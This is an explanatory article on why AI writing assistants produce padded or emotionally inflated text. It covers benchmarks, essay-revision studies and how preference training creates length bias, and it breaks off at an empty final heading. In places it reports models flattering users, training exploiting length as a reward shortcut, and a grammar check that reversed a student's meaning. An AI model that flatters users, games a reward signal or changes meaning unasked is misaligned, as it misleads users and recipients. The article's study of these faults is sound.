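# Long-winded and emotionally intense text from AI writing assistants, and its effect on users and recipients

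## What counts as too long or too intense?

AI writing assistants compose or edit text on request. The best-known are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The user types a request into a chat window, and a large language model generates the text one small piece at a time. People use these tools for emails, reports, condolence notes and job applications. A common complaint is that the text is longer or more effusive than what the user would have written.

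The habit matters partly because people now use these tools for so much ordinary writing. In March 2026, Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,021 American adults for the research group Epoch AI. About half had used an AI service in the past week, and 59% of those users had at some point asked one to write or edit text. That is roughly three in ten American adults, not counting those who hadn't used AI that week. For office work, *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified about 175,000 prompts typed into Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat during one week of February 2026. Almost a quarter were requests to edit text. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) lists writing among the leading uses of ChatGPT, which has more than a billion users.

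Researchers call the use of such text in messages to other people AI-mediated communication. *From Text to Self* (Fu, Foell and colleagues, 2024) takes its definition from earlier work by Hancock and colleagues. The definition covers communication between people in which a computational agent "operates on behalf of a communicator ...". This includes tools other than chatbots, such as the one-tap replies that email programs suggest.

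### Replies and drafts

A *reply* is text the assistant addresses to the user, such as an answer to a question about tax deadlines. A *draft* is text the assistant writes or edits for the user to send or publish. The *recipient* of a draft reads it as the user's own words. Only drafts count as AI-mediated communication, because only the user reads a reply.

Padding causes different problems in a reply to the user than in a draft for the user to send. A wordy reply wastes the user's time, but the user asked the question, knows that a machine wrote the answer, and can skim it or ask for a shorter one. With a wordy draft, the user has to cut the padding or leave the recipient to read it. The recipient didn't ask for an assistant's help and often doesn't know that the user had any.

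Replies and drafts differ even more when the language is emotional. Lavish praise in a reply is a machine flattering its user, but in a draft it appears to the recipient to be the sender's own opinion of them. A participant in the study by Fu and colleagues worried about this, saying that "friends who know me will know that's not me".

An assistant's response often contains text for both the user and the recipient, with the draft between an opening and a closing line to the user. A study that measures the length of the whole response will therefore overstate how much the recipient has to read if the user copies only the draft.

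### Verbosity

*Verbosity* here means length beyond what the task needs, so judging it requires some idea of what would have been enough. A forty-page contract may need every clause, but a three-sentence answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" is probably verbose, because one sentence is enough.

In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) measure excess length with YapBench, a set of 304 prompts that a very short response can satisfy: factual questions, one-line coding tasks, and inputs so vague that the assistant should just ask what the user means. For each prompt, they wrote a "minimal sufficient answer", the shortest text that answers correctly and leaves an ordinary user needing nothing more. Removing anything from it should make it wrong or unclear. A model's score on a prompt is the number of characters by which its response exceeds this baseline,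 or zero if the response is no longer than the baseline.

The standard is strict. If the baseline for the Australian question is the single word "Canberra", at 8 characters, then "The capital of Australia is Canberra." has 37 characters and scores 29. Few people would object to that sentence, so a small excess means little. Scores also can't go below zero, so an answer too short to be useful scores as well as a perfect one. The score measures only excess length, so someone has to check correctness separately.

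Borisov and colleagues rewrote or dropped prompts when reviewers kept disagreeing about the minimal answer. That is reasonable for questions about capital cities and shell commands, but reviewers would disagree about most drafts. An email to a colleague has to keep up a working relationship as well as pass on a fact, and two sensible people will disagree about how many words that takes. The baseline for a draft therefore has to be the shortest text that does what the user wants with that particular recipient, including a greeting if the two normally exchange one.

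### A late report

The following example is invented. A user asks an assistant for a note telling a colleague, Sam, that the quarterly report will be two days late, arriving on Thursday instead of Tuesday. A plain version takes 26 words:

> Hi Sam, you'll have the quarterly report on Thursday instead of Tuesday. Sorry for the delay, and let me know if that's a problem.

A padded and effusive version takes 116:

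> Hi Sam,
>
> I hope this message finds you well! I wanted to reach out regarding the quarterly report that was due to you on Tuesday. I am so incredibly sorry, but it will be two days late, which means that you will receive it on Thursday rather than on Tuesday. I completely understand how deeply frustrating this must be, and I take full responsibility for letting you down. While timelines can always shift, I am doing everything I can to meet this new date. Your patience and support truly mean the world to me, and you are an absolutely amazing colleague! Please don't hesitate to reach out if you have any questions or concerns at all.

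The surplus comes in several kinds, and some of them do more harm than others.

| Surplus part | Wording in the note | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Filler | "I hope this message finds you well!" | Delays the news |
| Restatement | "I wanted to reach out regarding the quarterly report that was due to you on Tuesday" | Announces a subject that the next sentence covers anyway |
| Intensifier | "so incredibly", "deeply", "truly", "absolutely" | Raises the feeling without adding a fact |
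| Unearned apology | "I take full responsibility for letting you down" | Admits a fault that the user never mentioned |
| Caveat | "While timelines can always shift" | Makes Thursday sound less certain |
| Unearned praise | "you are an absolutely amazing colleague" | Thanks Sam for patience that Sam has not yet shown |
| Closing offer | "Please don't hesitate to reach out if you have any questions or concerns at all" | Swaps a useful question (is Thursday a problem?) for a formula |

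The filler takes Sam a second or two to read, but the caveat and the apology change what the note means. The delay may be entirely the finance team's fault for sending its figures late, yet Sam now has a written admission from the user. Sam may also wonder whether so much remorse means the delay will be longer than two days.

An assistant might well add a line above the note to congratulate the user on letting Sam know early, and a line below it to offer a more formal version. Those lines are part of the assistant's reply to the user, so Sam sees them only if the user pastes them in by accident.

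### Emotional intensity

*Emotional intensity* means the strength of feeling a text expresses, positive or negative, compared with what the situation or the user's own wording calls for. As with length, the amount alone doesn't show whether a text is excessive. The long note to Sam would be less absurd if Sam had lost a client because of the delay, and easier to defend if the user had typed "I feel awful about this, please make sure Sam knows".

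The two yardsticks can conflict. A user who types a furious message to a landlord may be better served by a calmer one, and may have opened the assistant for that reason. In that case the assistant should tone down the anger, but doing so would be interference if the user had asked only for a spelling check. The judgment has to rest on what the user asked for, and requests about tone are often a matter of degree. One participant in the study by Fu and colleagues complained of wanting an email "3% more polite" and getting one that overdid the politeness.

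An assistant can also get the tone wrong by making it too flat. Suppose, in another invented case, that the user had typed "Sam, bad news, the report's slipping to Thursday. I owe you a coffee" and asked the assistant to tidy it up. The assistant returns "Please note that the revised delivery date for the quarterly report is Thursday." This is short and not gushing, but it leaves out the line about coffee, which was the only sign that these two people get on.

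*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) gives a real case. A student had joked that self-driving cars might sound like something out of *Back to the Future*. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, told to expand the essay, replaced the film reference with "futuristic fiction" becoming "a tangible reality". A revision can add emotional vocabulary while removing the writer's opinions and jokes.

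The method used by Abdulhai and colleagues also offers one way to estimate what the user would have written. They took 86 student essays from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, each with expert feedback and the student's own second draft. They gave three language models the same first drafts and feedback, then compared the models' revisions with the students'. The students' revisions show how each writer would have changed the essay without AI, though they are not necessarily better. No such comparison exists when a user asks for a note from scratch, so judgements about intensity are less reliable there.

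### How developers make an assistant

Developers build an assistant in stages, and its style can change at each one. In *pretraining*, a model adjusts its internal numbers to get better at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue a document in almost any style, terse or flowery, but it does not reliably do what a person asks. Developers then train it on examples of good answers to requests. If those answers are thorough and warm, the model's answers will tend to be too.

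A model does not learn from examples alone which of two acceptable answers is better. Developers therefore collect *preference data*, records of which of two or more responses people rated higher. A rater might see both notes to Sam and mark one as better. Developers also use language models, called *LLM judges* in this role, to make some of these comparisons.

Developers use many such comparisons to train a *reward model*, which gives any response a numerical score. In the standard set-up, the gap between two responses' scores determines the predicted chance that a rater would prefer one to the other. Equal scores mean even odds, and a larger gap means a higher chance that the rater would prefer the higher-scoring response. The data typically record which response the rater chose, but not why. If raters picked a longer note because it stated the new date more clearly, the reward model may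 still end up giving longer responses higher scores.

The next step is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. The assistant writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier version of the model, because otherwise the assistant can produce strange text that scores well.

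*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons but no separate reward model. It adjusts the assistant directly to make the preferred response in each pair more probable and the rejected one less probable, both relative to a fixed copy of the model from before this training.

Under either method, the assistant can learn whatever the raters rewarded, including a preference for longer answers whose content is no better (*length bias*). The rater's position also matters, because a rater comparing two notes to Sam has never met Sam and does not have to send either note.

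### Measuring satisfaction

Preference data are one of several records of what people like. Researchers can ask users for a *rating*, offer them a *pairwise choice* between two responses, count the *edits* they make before using a text, or measure *acceptance*, meaning whether they keep the text at all. They can also track *later behaviour*, such as whether the user comes back next month or starts adding "keep it short" to every request.

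These measures can give different results even for the same people in the same week. In 2023, Fu and colleagues had participants keep a diary of real messages they revised with AI tools. Across 226 entries, participants rated their experience 7.1 out of 10 on average. In interviews, many of the same participants called the drafts bloated or overemotional and said they had cut them down. A user may be glad of a starting point and still delete half of it, and participants gave their ratings after editing. Average ratings also rose from 5.7 on the first day to about 7.4 on the remaining days, which the researchers attributed to practice, so the ratings partly reflect users' skill with the tools.

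Acceptance has a different weakness: it depends on how much the user cares. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) surveyed 1,106 employed adults about ten kinds of work, not just writing. Workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and heavily reworked or mostly redid 5%. Epoch AI warns that the amount of editing does not directly measure quality, and found no consistent link between editing and time saved. Someone in a hurry may send Sam all 116 words because cutting them takes effort.

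Pairwise choices avoid that problem, since picking one text takes no more work than picking the other. But when both notes are padded, the user still picks one, and the record will not show that they wanted neither. Later behaviour reflects experience over a longer period, but it also depends on price, habit and which tool an employer has bought.

Many of these disagreements stem from the difference between *stated preference*, what people say they want, and *revealed preference*, what they choose or rate highly. A person can say in a survey that they want short answers and then pick the longer of two. The choice is not necessarily better evidence of what they want, because a quick comparison can favour whatever looks thorough, and they may not be annoyed by the length until they read it all later.

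All of these measures also reflect the judgment of the user, or of a rater standing in for one. Sam doesn't rate the note, and if it annoys Sam, the developer will probably never hear about it.

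## How wordy and how emotional is the text these tools produce?

Length is easier to measure than emotion, and easiest when a question needs only a few words in reply, so the most precise figures come from answers to such questions. There is less evidence on emails, and even less on emotional tone.

### Simple questions

YapBench, the test of excess length by Borisov and colleagues, has 304 prompts. Of these, 126 are requests for a single fact and 118 are requests for a single command or line of code. The other 60 contain almost no information, such as "help", a row of smileys, or the number 42.

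A response's *YapScore* is the number of characters it has beyond the shortest sufficient answer. For the freezing point of water in Celsius, that answer is one character, "0". One wordy response uses two accurate sentences to give the temperature on two scales, specify standard atmospheric pressure and warn that impurities can shift the result. Borisov and colleagues count 147 characters in it, so its YapScore is 146.

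To score a whole model, they take the median YapScore in each group and average the three medians. Using medians keeps a few very long responses from dominating the result. The score excludes formatting symbols and hidden reasoning. Across the 76 models tested, typical excess ranged from 23 characters (about four words) to 1,427 (roughly 240 words). Models in the middle of the ranking added about 270 characters. The table gives the typical excess for eight of the models.

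| Model | Vague input | Single fact | One line of code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 50 | 21 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 218 | 51 | 23 | 97 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 49 | 396 | 167 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 335 | 87 | 257 | 226 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 284 | 130 | 442 | 285 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 391 | 196 | 1,033 | 540 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,200 | 986 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

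Many models added the most unnecessary text when answering coding requests. When asked for the Git command that shows a project's state, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the two-word answer, then explained the output, gave a sample of it and listed variations. When the input was vague, models tended to guess what the user wanted. Gemini 3 Flash responded to "42" with facts about Douglas Adams, molybdenum, rainbows, Jackie Robinson and Spider-Man. Some of the extra text was flattery. DeepSeek V3.2 began its response to "Who discovered penicillin?" with "That's an excellent question!"

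There is only weak evidence that assistants have become steadily wordier, although GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, finished first. Among the 57 models with known release dates, the correlation between date and excess length is 0.21, so date accounts for only about 4% of the variation. The excess for OpenAI's models fell from 253 characters for GPT-4 Turbo to 167 for GPT-4o and 87 for GPT-5.2. GLM-4.5 finished last, while GLM-4.7, a later model from the same developer, finished fourth. Letting a model reason before it answers does not consistently reduce the excess. It halved the excess for DeepSeek V3.2 and tripled it for Qwen-Plus.

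These scores may not match what people see in a chat app. Borisov and colleagues sent each prompt directly to the model, without the standing instructions that developers add in products such as ChatGPT. More importantly, none of the 304 prompts is a request for a draft. The researchers list "drafting a careful message" among the tasks where detail can be useful, and plan to add such tasks so the benchmark does not simply reward short answers.

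### Longer tasks

Longer tasks seldom have a single shortest answer that is sufficient, so researchers compare the models' text with what people wrote for the same task. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) includes this comparison for answers to legal questions, *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) for reviews of scientific papers, and *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic* (2026) for students' written exercises.

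| Task | People's average | Range of models' averages | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal research answers | 536 words | about 350 to 2,320 words | *Legal Research Bench* |
| Reviews of scientific papers | 155 words | 194 to 516 words | *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* |
| Students' reflections | 440 characters | 1,578 to 2,329 characters | *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic* |
| Students' short answers | 92 characters | 204 to 306 characters | *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic* |

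The length of human text is not always a good target, since a student may write 92 characters just to be finished. The legal answers are a better benchmark because experts wrote them as complete and correct references. Only GPT-5.4-mini used fewer words than the experts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used more than four times as many.

In the legal test, the models that wrote more also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. That probably reflects the strength of the models more than any benefit of length, because GPT-5.5 had the second-highest accuracy with answers of only about 990 words. In a sample of answers that the researchers read, most of the extra text was structure and exposition. The models added section headings, worked through every element of a statute, including undisputed ones, and recited background that the question did not call for, while the experts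 stated the holding and the controlling authorities.

Sometimes the extra words are useful. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) compares AI drafts of a letter that many American doctors have to send, asking an insurer to approve a treatment in advance. Claude Sonnet 4.5's letters averaged 610 words, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 466 and GPT-4o's 372. The longer letters more often cited clinical trials and included a follow-up plan, and the shorter ones tended to leave out material that could strengthen the request. The comparison doesn't include letters written by doctors, so it can't show whether 610 words is too many.

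Word counts are also a poor guide to how hard a text is to read. Among the twelve models that reviewed scientific papers, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the longest reviews, at 516 words, but they scored 13.7 on a reading-level scale based on years of schooling, close to the 13.1 for reviews by people. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the shortest reviews, at 194 words, but they scored 25.4 because it used very long sentences and difficult words.

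### What professional writers cut

Editing can show which words are surplus, which a comparison of lengths can't. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) asked eight writers to mark up model-written paragraphs and describe the faults in their own words. The researchers condensed the resulting 50 labels into seven categories, which 18 writers then used to edit 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. Most of the paragraphs were literary fiction, and the rest were travel writing, food writing, personal essays and advice.

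Two of the categories are directly about excess. *Unnecessary or redundant exposition* means repeating a point or spelling out what the reader can infer. *Purple prose* is writing so elaborate that it distracts from its subject, usually because it has too many adjectives and metaphors. The other categories are cliché, poor sentence structure, awkward word choice, inconsistent tense, and lack of specificity and detail. A paragraph can be both padded and vague, and adding the missing detail usually makes it longer.

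The writers made 8,035 edits, about eight per paragraph. Awkward wording accounted for 28% of them, sentence structure for 20%, redundant exposition for 18% and cliché for 17%. Purple prose, vagueness and tense made up the remaining 17% or so. The researchers had told the models to avoid clichés and ornamental language, and without that instruction there would probably have been more of both. Clichés and awkward phrases were rarer in the paragraphs that writers rated more highly, but redundant exposition stayed at about the same level.

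One of the edits shows that cutting overwrought language need not make a text colder. A model had described a mother's sobs as coming from a "deep well of unspoken expectations" and leaving behind "a residue of weary resilience". The writer replaced this with a run of short sentences that ends "She cried without relief." The new version is much plainer and at least as sad.

The percentages are rough because editors disagree. When three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, their agreement on which phrases needed work was 0.57, where 1 is a perfect match. It fell to 0.23 when a match also required the same category. In a follow-up test in the same project, writers generally preferred paragraphs in which a model had found and rewritten the weak phrases to the unedited versions, but they liked other writers' edits more.

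All three models are now more than two years old, and it isn't clear how much has changed. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) reviews research and public complaints up to 1 October 2026. Its categories include "excessive elaboration" and "canned empathy" (the same generic reassurance whatever the user has disclosed). Some users were still complaining, while others reported clearer prose. There were few comparable measurements for the newest releases, so nobody can yet reliably quantify the improvement.

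### Emotional words in revised essays

The most direct measurement of emotional language comes from Abdulhai and colleagues, who had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku revise student essays about self-driving cars. They identified emotional words using a standard list that labels English words as positive or negative and links them to emotions such as fear, joy and trust. They measured the density of these words, so an essay did not score higher just for being longer.

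When the students revised their own essays, the density of each kind of emotional word typically changed by less than 5%. When the models made a general revision, the density of positive words rose by 37–54%, words associated with trust by 17–53%, and negative words by 24–38%. The increases in positive and negative words are smaller than Abdulhai and colleagues state in their introduction, which says that both roughly doubled. The shifts were larger when the models revised without seeing an expert's feedback on the essay.

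These figures come from a word list, which ignores context, so they do not show that the essays felt 50% more emotional. A revision that discussed safety and accidents at greater length could gain both positive and negative words without becoming more heated. Abdulhai and colleagues did not ask readers how emotional the essays seemed. The result is good evidence that models change the emotional vocabulary of a text, but weaker evidence about how the text affects people.

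The grammar of the essays, by contrast, became more impersonal. In general revisions, the models cut pronouns by 40–60% and increased adjectives by 57–90%, while the students' own revisions usually changed each part of speech by less than 5%. The models also replaced far more of the vocabulary than the students did. On a scale where zero means the same words in the same proportions, students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3, while Claude 3.5 Haiku, the lowest-scoring of the three models, averaged 0.476.

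Abdulhai and colleagues tested five kinds of instruction: a general revision, a "minimal" revision, a grammar check, completing an essay from its first paragraph, and expanding on its ideas. The minimal revisions still cut pronouns by 31–56%. However, for these revisions the researchers told the model to "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count". A person given that instruction might also change most of the sentences, so the result doesn't show that models ignore requests for minimal edits.

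### Changes in meaning

The grammar check is a better test of whether a tool makes unrequested changes, since the user has asked only for grammar corrections. Abdulhai and colleagues looked for changes in content using an *embedding*, which converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They measured how much each essay's list changed after the grammar check.

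Grammar edits shifted the essays roughly three times as far when the prompt also contained an expert's feedback. The average shifts were 0.010 to 0.013 with the essay alone, compared with 0.033 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini when the feedback was included. The feedback covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so it conflicted with the request for grammar corrections, and the models seem to have partly followed both. The smaller figures apply to users who paste in a text and ask only for a grammar check.

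An individual edit can seriously change a text even when the average change is small. One student had argued that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude 3.5 Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, changed this to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It removed the "perhaps" but kept the conclusion that America was not ready, so the student's reason now supported the opposite conclusion. A user who trusted the tool to correct grammar might not reread the sentence.

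### Essays written with a chatbot

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a randomised trial in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They assigned 45 people to write without AI and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini, to use however they liked. Of those 55, 28 either didn't use it or used it lightly, for example to look something up or get advice. The other 27 had it generate much of the text.

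The heavy users rated their essays as less creative than the unaided group rated theirs, and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with the result. They also reported struggling about as much with the writing, so their satisfaction doesn't seem to come from finding it easier. Light users gave ratings similar to the unaided group's, and their essays resembled unaided ones in content.

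Heavy users' essays contained about half as many pronouns as unaided essays and a third more adjectives. They were also more likely to take no side, even though the essays were supposed to argue a position. The researchers used GPT-4o to classify the essays, and the share it labelled neutral was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the unaided group. This is a relative increase, so if 20 in every 100 unaided essays had been neutral, about 34 in every 100 heavy users' essays would have been.

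Access to the assistant was assigned at random, but participants chose how much to use it. People with no strong opinion about money and happiness may have been more willing to let a chatbot write the essay, so some of the gap between heavy users and the unaided group could have existed before they started writing. The assistant, GPT-4o mini, is also a small model from 2024. The finding about voice is probably the most reliable, because the revision study had a similar result using different models and comparing versions of the same essays.

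Abdulhai and colleagues looked for similar effects in professional writing. They compared about 18,000 reviews of 9,000 papers submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference. Each paper had one review that a detection tool classified as human and one that it classified as AI-generated. The AI-generated reviews gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 against 4.13 on a ten-point scale. The study's abstract describes the difference as a full point, but by these averages it is 0.3. The reviews differed more clearly in content, with human reviewers 58% more likely to criticise a paper for lack of clarity and AI-generated reviews 136% more likely to mention reproducibility. Reviewers who have a model write their reviews may differ from those who don't, so the model may not account for all of these differences.

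### Softened language

Users also complain of the opposite problem, that assistants tone down what they want to express. Li, Qu and Chang (2026), in *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?*, use the term *tone policing* for softening intense expressions or discouraging negative ones. They looked for this and four other unwanted behaviours in 24 creative-writing sessions with Gemini 3 Flash, one for each combination of four forms (folktale, poem, children's book and novel) and six subjects, including a serial killer and making breakfast.

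The three researchers judged the responses themselves and found tone policing in five of 24 sessions (20.8%). It appeared in half the folktales and in at most one session for each of the other forms. Their agreement was fairly good, at 0.63 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also found sycophancy in 91.7% of sessions, after a user asked for praise for the idea of brushing their teeth with soda, but their agreement on this was barely better than chance.

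Five sessions with one model are too few to establish how common tone policing is. The test was also narrower than that name suggests, because the prompt meant to provoke tone policing asked for a character's dialogue in slang or internet language. In none of the sessions did a user ask for a furious speech and get a polite one. A model that avoids slang in a folktale may be keeping to the style of the genre, and might still write rage or grief when asked.

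*Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about ordinary correspondence. The researchers built a game in which the player is a human-resources officer who has to send difficult emails, such as one telling a new employee that he can't have a private office. They collected more than 600 emails from people and language models. Gemini 3 Flash then rated each paragraph from 1 to 7 for formality and for empathy, meaning how much the writer tried to understand and help the recipient. Its ratings agreed well with human ones.

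The models' emails were longer than people's, and nearly all of them were both formal and empathetic. People's emails varied far more, and some were casual and curt. When a model rewrote a person's email to improve it, the email became more formal and empathetic, and the bluntest emails changed the most. This kind of excess differs from that of the gushing note to Sam, because an email can be full of consideration for the recipient without using exclamation marks.

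Some of that warmth was appropriate, since the instructions for the private-office email asked for a "warm, professional" message. Some players wrote curtly because they were annoyed at having failed the same level several times. GPT-4o, which judged whether each email had achieved its aim, passed 23.5% of people's emails, against 48% and 54% for the two best models. But these pass rates come from a single language model judging the output of others, and the extra length may have helped the models' emails pass.

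Making a model write bluntly was harder. Nguyen and colleagues asked Qwen 3 30B, a fairly small model, to rewrite emails so that they would score 1 out of 7 for both empathy and formality. It failed until they gave it examples of blunt emails written by people, and even then it had trouble imitating them. A customer whose complaint a company has ignored three times might have good reason to send such an email, though few people would want to send one to a colleague.

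## Why do the models write at such length, and can training correct it?

Much of the extra length comes from training on human preferences. Raters choose the longer of two responses slightly more often than the shorter one. The reward model learns to use length as a shortcut for predicting their choices, and training the assistant to score highly then makes it much wordier than those choices would justify. Researchers have tried many corrections, most of which shorten the text, but some also remove necessary detail. Nearly all the tests of these corrections use other language models as judges.

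### How a slight preference grows

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and turns the scores of two responses into a probability:

> chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

This is the logistic function of the difference in reward. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

Suppose, to take an invented case, that a reward model has ended up scoring responses like this:

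> reward = quality + 0.6 × ln(words)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so every doubling of the word count adds about 0.42. If two responses are equally good, one of 200 words beats one of 100 words about 60% of the time. Someone reading the raters' choices might not notice a bias of that size.

Stretching a response from 100 words to 400 adds about 0.83 to its reward, which is enough to outweigh a loss of quality. If the padding lowers quality by 0.5, the padded response still scores 0.33 higher than the original and has a 58% chance of being preferred, compared with 38% if the two were the same length.

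RLHF can exaggerate the raters' preference for length, because it pushes the assistant towards whatever scores highest instead of just reproducing the raters' odds. The main restraint is a penalty for drifting from the earlier model, and a number called β sets the penalty's strength. At the mathematical optimum, training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(reward/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. With β at 0.1, this multiplies the odds of a 200-word response over an equally good 100-word one by 64, although raters favoured the longer one by only 1.5 to 1. With β at 0.5, it multiplies them by 2.3. Real training stops short of the optimum, but a lower β still allows more exaggeration.

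Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found this pattern in real data. In the public set of conversations they used, the preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. (A token is the piece of text a model reads or writes at each step, about three-quarters of an English word.) After training on these pairs, a small model wrote responses about twice as long as those in the data. Lower values of β produced longer responses.

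Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. It treats β × ln(new probability / original probability) as the reward for a response, and training widens the gap in reward between the chosen and rejected responses. If the chosen ones tend to be longer, making long responses more probable is an easy way to widen that gap. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO itself is also sensitive to length. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a longer response gives training more terms to adjust.

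### How much of the improvement is length?

In *A Long Way to Go*, a foundational study of length in RLHF, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of preferences: human ratings of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on a technical forum (Stack), and machine-generated preferences about conversations (RLCD).

| Preferences | How often the longer response won | Average output before and after RLHF | Share of reward gain left at equal length |
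|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 100 to 230 tokens | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 203 to 257 tokens | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 59 to 94 tokens | 27% |

The last column comes from sorting responses by length into groups 20 tokens wide and comparing the rewards before and after training within each group. A model that had learned to write better answers should score higher than before at the same length. On WebGPT, scores at the same length barely rose, and almost all of the gain in reward came from longer responses. The forum answers look better on this measure, but they were already close to the length limit, so they had little room to get longer.

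Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that considered only length, giving the highest score to responses that hit a target, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. The model trained this way beat its starting version in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, against 58% for ordinary RLHF. On the other two datasets, training on length alone did one percentage point better than ordinary RLHF.

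These results don't show that RLHF teaches a model only to write more. The judges were simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models, which may themselves favour length. The WebGPT model trained on length also averaged only 118 tokens, whereas the longest of eight responses from the starting model averaged 141 but won only 48% of comparisons. Training on length must therefore have changed something else as well. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting model kept the trained model from repeating itself to fill space, so it became more descriptive. The results are stronger evidence of a weakness in the reward models, which achieved little more than a word count could.

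To find out why a small imbalance in the data had such a large effect, the researchers also tracked how confidently the reward model ranked each training pair. On most pairs, its confidence stayed near zero. The pairs it ranked confidently were mostly ones in which the longer response had won. When it was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer response above a shorter one that was preferred. Length is easy for a model to detect, while the reasons one answer is better than another vary from question to question.

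### LLM judges and length-controlled scoring

Developers often use LLM judges to check whether a new model is better than an old one. If the judge also favours length, the test rewards long-windedness when it should penalise it. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured this bias on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's response with one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The *win rate* is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model.

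The baseline model has a 50% win rate against itself. Its win rate fell to 22.9% when Dubois and colleagues asked it to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information, and rose to 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. A developer could therefore raise a model's leaderboard ranking by adding one sentence to the prompt asking for more detail.

Their remedy was to estimate what the win rate would be if both responses had the same length. They fitted this model to the judge's decisions:

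> chance of winning = logistic(difference between the models + effect of length + effect of the instruction)

The length term depends on how many more characters one response has than the other, and it levels off when the difference is large. With this term set to zero in the fitted formula, the baseline's recalculated win rate ranged only from 41.9% when concise to 51.6% when detailed.

The adjusted rankings also agreed more closely with those of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from anonymous models. The correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

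A length-controlled win rate removes the bonus for length, but it does not reward brevity. If two models give equally good answers and one uses half as many words, they tie. The measure also depends on how well the judge recognises quality. Borisov and colleagues describe earlier research in which GPT-4, acting as judge, systematically preferred long answers to trivial maths questions, even when those answers were wrong.

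### Training on reasoning tasks

Developers now also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths and coding. This training does not need a rater, but it may still make responses longer. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, reports that GRPO, an algorithm often used for this training, has an optimisation bias that "artificially increases response length", especially when the output is wrong.

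Some developers use reward models that grade each step of the reasoning instead of only the result. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that these reward models also have a strong length bias, and that reasoning models produce a newer kind of padding called "stalling tokens".

These findings cover the whole output, including reasoning that the user may never see and that makes up much of the text, so they don't show that the final answer gets longer. On the short questions in YapBench, turning on reasoning had no consistent effect on length. There is no good evidence yet that reasoning training makes emails or other drafts wordier.

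### Penalising length

The simplest correction is to subtract a fixed amount of reward for every word. In the invented example, a penalty of 0.003 per word subtracts 0.9 when a response grows from 100 words to 400, slightly more than the 0.83 bonus for the added length. But the bonus grows more slowly as responses get longer, while the penalty grows at a constant rate. Going from 50 words to 100 still raises the total reward, because it adds 0.42 to the bonus and only 0.15 to the penalty. Going from 400 to 800 adds the same bonus but increases the penalty by 1.2, so the assistant would avoid a long answer even when the extra words improved it a good deal.

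Length penalties can also disrupt training. When Singhal and colleagues tried one, the reward did not rise on WebGPT or the technical forum. On the conversations, the average output fell from 94 tokens to 72, but the new model won only 44% of comparisons with ordinary RLHF. Tripling the penalty for drifting from the original model cut WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to 120, with a win rate of 45%. The simulated judges may favour length, so part of this apparent loss of quality may not be real.

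Park and colleagues added a penalty to DPO based on the difference in length between the chosen and rejected responses. The model learns less from a pair when the rater chose the longer response, because its length accounts for part of the choice, and more when the rater chose the shorter one. The penalty brought lengths back close to those of the starting model. Compared with ordinary DPO at the same average length, win rates improved by close to 20% on conversations and 15% on summaries.

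*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* describes training changes that cut output by 10–40% while improving performance, including on benchmarks. GPT-4, rather than people, judged the results.

### Separating length from quality

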